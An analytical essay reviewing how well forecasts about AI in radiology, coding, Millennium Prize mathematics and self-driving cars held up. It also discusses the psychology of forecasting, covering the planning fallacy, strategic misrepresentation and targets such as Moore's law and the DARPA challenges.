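Hinton told a conference in Toronto in the autumn of 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

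The forecast was about what software would be able to do. The advice to stop training radiologists also assumed that reading images was most of the job, that regulators and insurers would let software do it unsupervised, and that doctors would not start ordering more scans.

Radiologists mostly disputed those assumptions. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, replied that AI would not replace radiologists, but that radiologists who used it would replace those who didn't. Davenport and Dreyer (2018), in *AI Will Change Radiology, but It Won't Replace Radiologists*, pointed out that radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and that each program then available looked for one kind of finding in one kind of scan.

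The radiologists were right about jobs. Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and that average pay had risen 48% in ten years to $520,000. Mousa also cited a study in which radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses AI heavily, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

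The record on accuracy is more favourable to Hinton. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported breast screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram in ordinary screening, while in AI-supported screening, software first estimated the risk and a single radiologist read most of the images with its help. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, with no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

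The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it shows only that software can take over much of a second reader's work, which is much less than Hinton predicted. *Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested radiologists and leading general-purpose AI models on 50 difficult cases. The radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and the best model 30%. Much stronger models have come out since, so this result is a poor guide to how AI compared with radiologists when Hinton's ten years ran out in the autumn of 2026. It does show that he was wrong about five years, except for narrow tasks such as looking for one disease in one type of image.

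Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, which is close to what Langlotz had said. A medical student who took the 2016 advice would have stayed out of a profession that was short of staff in 2025.

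### Programming

Amodei made his forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, on 10 March 2025. He expected that within "three to six months" AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". He did not specify whose code he meant. These periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026. In the same answer he said that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions, but most people who quote him leave this out.

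Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive and an engineer by training, disagreed publicly the next day and guessed 20 to 30%. Like Amodei, Krishna had a commercial interest, since IBM also sells AI tools, but his figure was much closer for the industry as a whole. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that April that AI had written perhaps 20 to 30% of his company's code. The analytics company DX, which tracks more than 135,000 developers, estimated in its report for the last quarter of 2025 that AI had written about 22% of the code they merged into their projects.

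In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that it was true even at Anthropic in the ordinary sense.

Amodei's 90% forecast is now true of Anthropic. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the figure from a securities filing. That is a year after Amodei's six months ended, although the company may have passed 90% earlier. His second forecast, that AI would write essentially all code, was still not quite met at Anthropic six months after it fell due, unless "over 90%" counts as essentially all.

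Other companies were behind. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both companies build AI models and employ people who are unusually keen to use them, so their figures are weak evidence about programmers at a bank or a tax office, who maintain old systems under strict rules. Amodei's words most naturally cover those programmers too, so he was clearly wrong about the industry in September 2025. He was also wrong about his own company, by up to a year. That is a large error for a six-month forecast, though it would matter little to someone choosing a career.

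The share of code written by AI is also a weak measure of how much work AI has taken over. According to Anthropic's filing, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who still typed as much as in 2024 would account for only about 2% of that total. AI could write the other 98% because code had become easy to produce in bulk, even if engineers wrote as much by hand as before.

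### A Millennium Prize Problem in eighteen months

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP quotes Hassabis as saying in January of that year that DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" another and would need "a year or year and a half", which meant a solution between January and July 2026. He didn't name the problem, but later press reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids.

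Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, took the opposite view five months later. In MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (2025), he said mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the open problems. AI's good results at the Mathematical Olympiad did not surprise him, because Olympiad problems follow patterns and he thought a machine could be trained to solve them, as teenagers are at training camps.

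Two other mathematicians interviewed for the article gave more detailed reasons. Sergei Gukov of the California Institute of Technology described a proof as a path of small steps. A school problem needs perhaps 40, while a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, might need a million lines of computer code. No machine could search all the possible paths of that length. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney thought that breakthroughs required new ways of thinking. He said that a computer could play the board game Go better than any person, but that inventing Go was a different matter. Both men had built AI tools for mathematics, so their doubts did not come from unfamiliarity with AI.

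### What the LEAP panel expected

LEAP surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public between 18 August and 15 September 2025. It asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

The experts' estimates varied widely around those medians. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of estimates were 95% or more, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

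Panelists also gave reasons for their forecasts, which LEAP sorted by whether the forecast was high or low. Many of those with high forecasts treated Hassabis's statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts either did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One expert cited Bridson instead. Those with high forecasts also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. They thought better language models would be enough if people worked with them and gave them specialised tools such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

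Forecasters who gave low estimates had more varied reasons. Some thought the problems required deep new concepts that language models could not produce, and that AI would need an entirely new design. One doubted that training could take a model beyond human experts, because the usual method rewards it for solving problems whose answers people can already check. Others pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. Many took into account the prize rules, which delay recognition of any solution for at least two years.

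Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who had also forecast driverless taxi rides, put the probability at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He told Reynolds that his biggest consideration was how seriously to take Hassabis. He also warned himself against treating the problem's fame as strong evidence of how long AI would take, because a problem that is extremely hard for people may be relatively easy for a machine with huge amounts of computing power. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

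Metaculus users were also cautious. In November 2025, they gave a 38% chance of "yes" on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). The table includes the medians for related questions on the site, which had far fewer forecasters.

| Forecast | Made | Median or stated date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: DeepMind solves one problem | January 2025 | January to July 2026 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
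| LEAP experts: AI solves or helps to solve one, with Clay's recognition | August to September 2025 | Between 2030 and 2040 | Proofs in September and November 2026, recognition pending |
| Metaculus: anyone solves the next one | November 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus: anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus: AI solves one independently, in a refereed journal | June 2026 | December 2035 | Proof exists, journal publication pending |

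The last of these forecasts comes from only 17 people, who answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Their median predicted date was still nine years away less than three months before an AI system found a proof.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

DeepMind's partners had been using AI to search for a "blow-up", a point where the equations make the fluid's speed infinite. They had found a likely blow-up for a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder. But Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* said that proving it might take years, and the prize problem concerns a fluid with friction and no walls. Hassabis's eighteen months had run out by 26 August 2026, when Brown University (2026) described the search by one of its professors, Javier Gómez-Serrano, as still in progress.

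OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. The equations apply Newton's second law to each small parcel of fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∆*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure (for a fluid of density 1), *ν* is the viscosity (internal friction), and *f* is any outside force. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. A second equation requires the fluid to be incompressible. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

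The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. According to statements A and B, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. According to statements C and D, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D.

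Anyone can choose a flow and rearrange the equation to calculate the force that would produce it. But if the flow's speed becomes infinite, the equation's other terms do too, and normally so does the calculated force. A proof therefore requires a flow whose infinite terms cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth. The flow in OpenAI's proof is a vortex that begins in a fluid at rest, spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the flow's total energy stays finite.

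People had already worked out most of the approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had shown how to stack an infinite series of smooth flows into one that blows up. Their method left the force too rough to meet the prize's conditions, and AI found a way to make it smooth enough. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

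OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, when its staff heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems. They assigned groups of AI agents to every open Millennium problem. The agents were copies of an unreleased model and could run code and exchange messages. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about frictionless fluids in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. Another model translated it into Lean and verified it in 17 more hours. A member of OpenAI's team put the computing cost at several million dollars.

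The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used AI to prove a blow-up for frictionless fluids with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their approach after hearing about it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the company had used their prompts or proofs. OpenAI acknowledges that anonymised data from their use of its products may have helped improve its models. The dispute affects who gets credit, but by either account AI found the proof.

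Another objection is that the result uses the force *f*, which most specialists leave out of the problem because they assumed it made no difference. Nobody knows whether the method can work without it. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* predicted that some specialists would call the result a loophole. This is a fair point about what mathematicians still want to know, but it has no bearing on the forecasts, which were about the prize problem as officially defined.

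Hassabis was therefore right that the problem would soon be solved, but he expected his own company to solve it, and a rival did so first with a different method. The proof came about two months after his eighteen months ended, which would still count as a success under the 30% rule of Fye and colleagues, since that rule allows an error of up to five months here. The panelists who relied on him made a good forecast partly from evidence that turned out to be wrong.

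### The Riemann hypothesis and the wider count

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the important zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Until autumn 2026, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that got thinner the higher they looked. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that a strip of constant width contains none. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, calls this a major breakthrough that falls short of proving the hypothesis.

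Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and Claude later came up with several surprising and crucial steps. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

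Two famous cases, whether successes or failures, could still be a misleading sample. OpenAI's October release does not rule this out. It covered at least 372 solved problems out of about 4,000 that the company had given its agents, a success rate of roughly 9%, and OpenAI has not published the list of failures (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026).

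A fixed list of problems gives a fairer test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the analysis found no sign that AI is good only at finding counterexamples.

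### Why the 2027 question could still resolve "no"

LEAP's resolution criteria count a problem as solved only if the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution and a panel of five mathematicians from the field agrees that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a refereed journal of worldwide repute publish the solution, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it. The institute then decides whether to convene a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, before awarding anything.

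Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI announced it, the required two years after publication would not end until September 2028. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would end in November 2028 at the earliest. To be recognised by the end of 2027, a proof had to be published by the end of 2025, as Mayland worked out when he gave the first deadline only a 2% chance of being met.

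The Clay Mathematics Institute can change its rules at any time, so the answer "no" is not quite certain. It can also relax some of its journal requirements if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, but this does not shorten the wait. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute defended the "unhurried nature" of its process and looked forward to a long struggle to understand the Riemann proof.

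If the question resolved "no", some forecasters who were wrong about AI would score better than some who were right. The Brier penalty would be 0.01 for the median expert's 10% and 0.0004 for Mayland's 2%. Someone who correctly expected a proof by 2027 but had not read the prize rules, and so answered 90%, would receive a penalty of 0.81. A panelist who answered 1% because they thought language models would never manage such a proof would get a nearly perfect score. The median of 10% is also hard to interpret, because it is too high for experts who knew about the two-year rule, while those who did not know gave a low probability to something that happened within 15 months.

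The answer for 2030 is less clear. If a journal published either proof in 2027, the two years would end in 2029. But the institute took more than seven years over the Poincaré conjecture, and the first version of the Riemann proof would fill about 250,000 pages. The rules also provide for awards to people and do not mention AI. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and that Bridson told the BBC the institute had not decided what to do about Alpöge. If the institute accepts a proof but gives nobody the money, LEAP's organisers may have to decide whether that counts.

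### Which doubts failed

The argument from past rates failed most clearly. One solution in 25 years implies about a 5% chance of another in the 14 months after LEAP's survey closed, and about a one in a thousand chance of two. The calculation is sound if the rate stays the same, but the forecasters who gave low probabilities had to rely on their other arguments for a reason to think AI would not change it.

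One doubt was that AI would need an entirely new design. OpenAI has not published the details of its model, but it describes agents that take written prompts, exchange messages and run code, with Lean checking the result. This is very close to what the forecasters who gave high estimates had in mind. The doubt that AI could be trained to surpass human experts also proved wrong. The agents did in four days what specialists had not managed in decades, although the agents had the specialists' papers to start from.

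Gukov was right that the path would be long, since even the shorter Riemann proof runs to tens of thousands of lines. But nobody had to search all the possible paths, because Claude started from a mathematician's strategy and OpenAI's agents followed a method close to that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Gukov himself had been working on ways to take many steps at once.

The claim that such problems need deep new ideas proved more accurate. People supplied the main idea for Navier–Stokes and the opening strategy for the Riemann hypothesis, so neither proof shows that AI can solve a problem of this kind without human guidance. The sceptics were wrong, however, to conclude that AI could not contribute anything essential. It is not yet clear how much of the later Riemann argument is conceptually new. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, believes that nobody yet fully understands it.

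Specialists were also slow to notice how quickly their assessments went out of date. In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, put its ability at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026) recounts in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that by May an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Insiders did no better over shorter periods. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying in August that the company had tried other major problems without success and had solved no Millennium problems "yet". Brown added that it had not spent much on each attempt. Within weeks, a newer model using far more computing had produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

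Bridson's remark of June 2025 may have been a fair description of the models he had seen, the best of which scored about 19% on the FrontierMath test. As a forecast it was badly wrong, because "very far away" turned out to mean 15 months. He has since changed his mind. In December 2026 he told the BBC that scientific advances once thought to be decades off might come much sooner, and that people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*

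## How public targets and expert doubt affect each other

Announcements about a technology's future can affect its progress, much as a rumour led OpenAI to take on the Millennium problems. Someone who hears that driverless taxis are five years away may invest in them, take a job building them, or dismiss the date as absurd and do neither. Those decisions help determine when the taxis arrive.

### Why announced dates run early

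People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have nobody to impress. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of all 37 met the date they considered most likely. Fewer than half met the date they gave for if everything went as badly as it could.

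Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the belief that one's own project will go to plan even when one knows that most similar projects ran late. When Buehler and colleagues had people think aloud while predicting, they mostly described the steps ahead and seldom mentioned earlier projects. They blamed past delays on outside causes that they did not expect to recur. The bias disappeared in an experiment where researchers told participants to connect their past experience with the new prediction. In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed instead that people do consult their memories but remember earlier tasks as shorter than they were. A company would have less excuse for this mistake because it keeps dated records.

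Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that organisations make the same mistake. They attribute overoptimistic forecasts to an "inside view", which starts from the plan for the project at hand, whereas an "outside view" starts from what happened to similar projects. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, learned the difference in the 1970s, when he was helping to write a school course on decision-making in Israel. His colleagues guessed that they needed about two more years. He then asked a curriculum design specialist on the team how other teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

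The specialist already knew those figures, yet his own guess was as optimistic as everyone else's. In an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman wrote that the outside view's accuracy in this case was surely a fluke. He claims only that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, doubts that honest error alone explains wrong forecasts. In 2002 he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine out of ten cost more than estimated. Across all the projects, actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would err in both directions and learn from their mistakes, and concluded that promoters understate costs on purpose to win approval. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation.

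One-sided errors do not prove deceit. If ten honest teams estimate the cost of ten equally expensive railways, some too high and some too low, and a government funds the three that look cheapest, all three will go over budget. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument in 2013. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from early budgets, and so counts later decisions to build something bigger as underestimates. The lack of learning is also weak evidence of lying, since the students who blamed one-off causes had not learned either.

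Competition for money and staff adds to the pressure for an early date. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers and investors have some reason to prefer a company that expects to launch in 2021 over one that says 2030. The more cautious company must then match the earlier date or explain why it is behind. This may be why, in 2016, BMW, Ford, Baidu, Lyft and the US transport secretary all settled on 2021, though they had different vehicles in mind. But 2021 was five years away, and people also say "five years" when they don't know. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

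### Telling honest optimism from strategy

An early target date doesn't by itself show whether the speaker believes it, but comparing what one company tells different audiences can help. A sincere optimist should give investors, customers and regulators the same date, while someone choosing dates for effect has reason to be bolder with investors and customers, who provide money, and more careful with regulators, who can impose penalties.

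In January 2021 Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. Two months later Tesla's staff discussed his forecasts with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the department's memo, CJ Moore, who directed Tesla's driver-assistance software, said that Musk's claim did not match engineering reality, and Tesla explained that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement". Tesla's staff were more cautious with the regulator than Musk was in public, but this does not prove that the difference was deliberate. Someone who extends a trend can sincerely expect a result that engineers describing the current software do not foresee.

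Repeated misses are also ambiguous, because someone might set a new date after missing one either as a strategy or because of the planning fallacy. Musk missed the end-of-2017 date for the drive from Los Angeles to New York, then said in May 2019 that Tesla would do it that year, but it did not. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* suggests that optimism explains more where political and organisational pressure is low, and misrepresentation more where it is high. Car companies seeking billions of dollars in 2016 were under a lot of pressure.

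How planners respond to a better forecasting method may reveal more than any of these comparisons. Flyvbjerg recommends reference class forecasting, in which planners collect the results of similar past projects, work out how often each size of overrun occurred, and adjust their estimate accordingly. An honest planner should welcome a more accurate number, while one who needs a low estimate to win approval will resist it. The method does not guarantee accuracy. Planners used it for the Edinburgh tram, as *The outside view* notes, but a shortened line still cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million and opened three years late. For a new technology, it may also be unclear which past projects are similar.

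### Why specialists may doubt too much

Buehler and colleagues also found the opposite error in observers, who overestimated how long another person would take to finish a task. They paid more attention to that person's past record and presumably knew less about the plan.

Several results in earlier sections fit this pattern. Shladover and Brooks, who were forecasting cars built by others, expected driverless taxis in cities later than they arrived. The executives in McKinsey's surveys were forecasting their own industry and gave dates that were too early. Most of the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 did not build large language models, and they were far too doubtful about these models. An exception is the LEAP experts, who do not build driverless taxis but seem to have expected too many of them.

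Knowing the obstacles well can make a project look less likely to succeed than it is, because a specialist can list the known obstacles but not the workarounds that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a specialist lists ten problems and gives each an 80% chance of being solved by the deadline. If the product needs all ten solutions and their chances are independent, the chance of success is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the engineers find a way to avoid solving five of the problems, it rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Waymo's mapped areas and remote helpers were workarounds of this kind.

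Specialists outside companies also know little about the money and people that companies will soon commit. A university researcher could judge what a dozen students would do in five years, but could not have known that General Motors would spend more than $10 billion on Cruise, or that OpenAI would set about 10,000 agents on one equation. This explains some excessive doubt, but ignorance of budgets is not the main problem, and company insiders are not better guides. They knew about the money and were still too optimistic about driverless cars.

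Reputation may also matter. A specialist who endorses a promise that fails looks gullible, but one who wrongly dismisses a promise has usually made the same mistake as many others. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in a 1990 economic model that managers who care about their reputations can rationally follow the crowd, because a shared mistake damages them less. However, researchers answered the 2022 AI survey anonymously and were still too doubtful. Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts found that those most in demand with the media tended to be more overconfident, so media attention can reward bold claims, whether optimistic or sceptical.

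How closely people work with a technology may affect how certain they are about it, as well as whether they are optimistic or sceptical. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, partly through interviews with their designers. He found that the designers had doubts about the missiles' accuracy because they knew how much judgement went into the tests. People who managed or relied on the missiles, but had not produced the test results, were more confident. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie named the certainty trough.

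Tesla's meeting with the DMV loosely fits the idea, because an engineer was less sure than the chief executive. But MacKenzie offered the trough as a rough sketch, and in 2005 the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found a different pattern among climate scientists. Climate modellers were sometimes too attached to their models to see the flaws, and scientists who worked with observations were often more critical. The trough also describes confidence rather than accuracy, so it does not show whether unsure designers are too doubtful or rightly unsure.

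### How a target can change the outcome

Sociologists who study technological expectations say people use forecasts to organise their work. Harro van Lente described in the 1990s how a promise can turn into a requirement. Researchers say that a technology could do something useful, funders accept the idea and set money aside, and the researchers then have to deliver the performance they promised. A firm that stays out has to justify its decision. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this work in 2006 and concluded that expectations attract investment, define roles and coordinate people who never meet. The evidence comes mainly from case studies, which can show people responding to a promise but not what they would have done without it.

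Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that became a target. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he extrapolated the trend. In 1975 he changed the expected pace to every two years. In the 1990s American chip-makers turned the forecast into a schedule by publishing a joint roadmap, which later became international. It listed what lenses, chemicals and test equipment would have to achieve by each future year. This helped suppliers coordinate, because a supplier that was ready three years before its customers wasted money, and one that was late delayed everyone else. The roadmap marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so the specialists' doubts showed where research was needed.

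The effect of the schedule itself is uncertain. Chips had been improving rapidly for almost 30 years before the first roadmap, and the cost of solar panels has fallen steeply without a comparable one. A schedule also could not remove physical difficulties. Intel planned its 10-nanometre chips for about 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019.

Public contests show the effect of a target over a shorter period. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) responded by offering $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. On 13 March 2004, fifteen vehicles set out and none finished. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went the farthest, getting stuck after 7.3 miles.

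DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again on 8 October 2005, nearly 19 months later. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 finalists went further than any vehicle had in 2004. In November 2007 six of 11 finalists completed a 60-mile course among other traffic in a mock town.

The leading teams spent more than the prize was worth, so the prize money alone cannot explain this. DARPA also gave them a common test, a fixed date and an audience. Buehler and colleagues found that students reported finishing about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline, which suggests that people often work to an imposed date even when they miss their own predictions. After the 2004 failure, every team knew what had gone wrong. One entrant, David Hall, designed a spinning laser sensor, and five of the six vehicles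 that finished in 2007 carried it. Google later hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams, including Urmson.

The improvement was real, but with no comparison group and two different desert courses, it is impossible to say how much of it the prize caused. Congress missed its own target by a wide margin, and almost 13 years passed between the mock-town contest and Waymo's first service open to the public. Anyone who judged the pace of progress by the years 2004 to 2007 would have had good reason to believe the dates companies announced in 2016.

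Targets can also make people take risks. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The New York Times reported that month that Uber's staff had been under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of the year and to prepare a demonstration ride for the new chief executive. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

### What happens when a date passes

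A missed date can lead funders to withdraw, which slows the work and seems to prove the doubters right. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some Russian sentences, and predicted that machine translation might be solved in three to five years. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. American government funding mostly stopped for more than a decade. The committee was right about the machines of 1966, but its report also influenced how soon better ones could appear, much as Vannevar Bush's doubts had affected missile development.

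The missed dates for self-driving cars also affected how people saw the technology. In a 2021 column for Deseret News, Jay Evensen wrote that he was losing hope of having a self-driving car to take him to the doctor in old age. Francesco Biondi, a 33-year-old specialist in driver behaviour, told him that such a car might come towards the end of Biondi's own life and that the industry had "assumed it would be much easier". The column does not mention that Waymo had opened its Phoenix service to the public the year before. In surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 55% in early 2022 to 68% a year later, though reports of crashes probably also contributed to the increase.

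Investors continued to fund some self-driving car companies after Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo. Two years later, Waymo raised $5.6 billion. Investors now seem to fund companies for the rides they provide rather than the plans they announce, which is a more useful response to a missed deadline than giving up on the technology.

### How definitions shift

Companies can also redefine a target as its date approaches. Tesla sold the software for its 2016 hardware, which was supposedly capable of Level 5, as "Full Self-Driving Capability" and later renamed it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In South Korea, Tesla has certified the system as Level 2, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025). On its Swedish website, Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving", as Realtid's *Domstol* reports. In 2026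 Tesla could truthfully say that it had delivered Full Self-Driving to hundreds of thousands of customers, although the law still required all of them to watch the road.

Doubters change definitions too, as Brooks did when he adopted a stricter definition of "driverless" by objecting to remote help. Sometimes a change only makes a definition more precise, as when Ford explained that its fully autonomous car would operate inside a boundary. A change is more than a clarification if it makes the speaker's earlier forecast easier to defend. Forecasters can prevent most of these disputes by writing down in advance how a forecast will be judged.

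### Tesla's claims in court

Judges and regulators have had to decide what kind of statement Tesla was making, and their answers have depended on who complained.

| Statement | Who complained | How the authorities treated it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy by various dates, 2019–2023 | Investors | Mostly opinion, with no sign that Musk disbelieved it | Dismissed, and the investors lost their appeal |
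| Every new car has the hardware for full self-driving | California buyers | A factual claim that could be false | No ruling on the merits; buyers cannot sue as a group for now |
| A Tesla will cross the country by itself by the end of 2017 | California buyers | Possibly misleading, but not seen by every buyer | No ruling on the merits |
| "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | California DMV | Misleading product names | Violation found; Tesla is contesting it |
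| The Full Self-Driving option | 88 owners in South Korea | A contract for some functions now and others later | Owners lost |

The main issue in the investors' case was what Musk believed. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, finding that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when he made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The Ninth Circuit agreed in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), finding that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions and that the investors had not shown that Musk did not honestly believe them. The judges gave little weight to Tesla's more cautious letters to California, which concerned a single feature. They also noted that Musk may have sold shares to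 raise money to buy Twitter. The court refused to rehear the case in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

A 2021 ruling by the same court had made such cases hard to win. The court rejected a suit over Musk's target of building 5,000 cars a week, although factory staff had told him the target was unreasonable. According to the law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, the law protects ambitious goals if the company adds meaningful warnings, and staff disagreement alone does not prove an intent to deceive. The self-driving case also ended before the investors could demand internal documents. Tesla's victory is therefore only weak evidence that Musk was sincere, and it does not show that his dates were reasonable.

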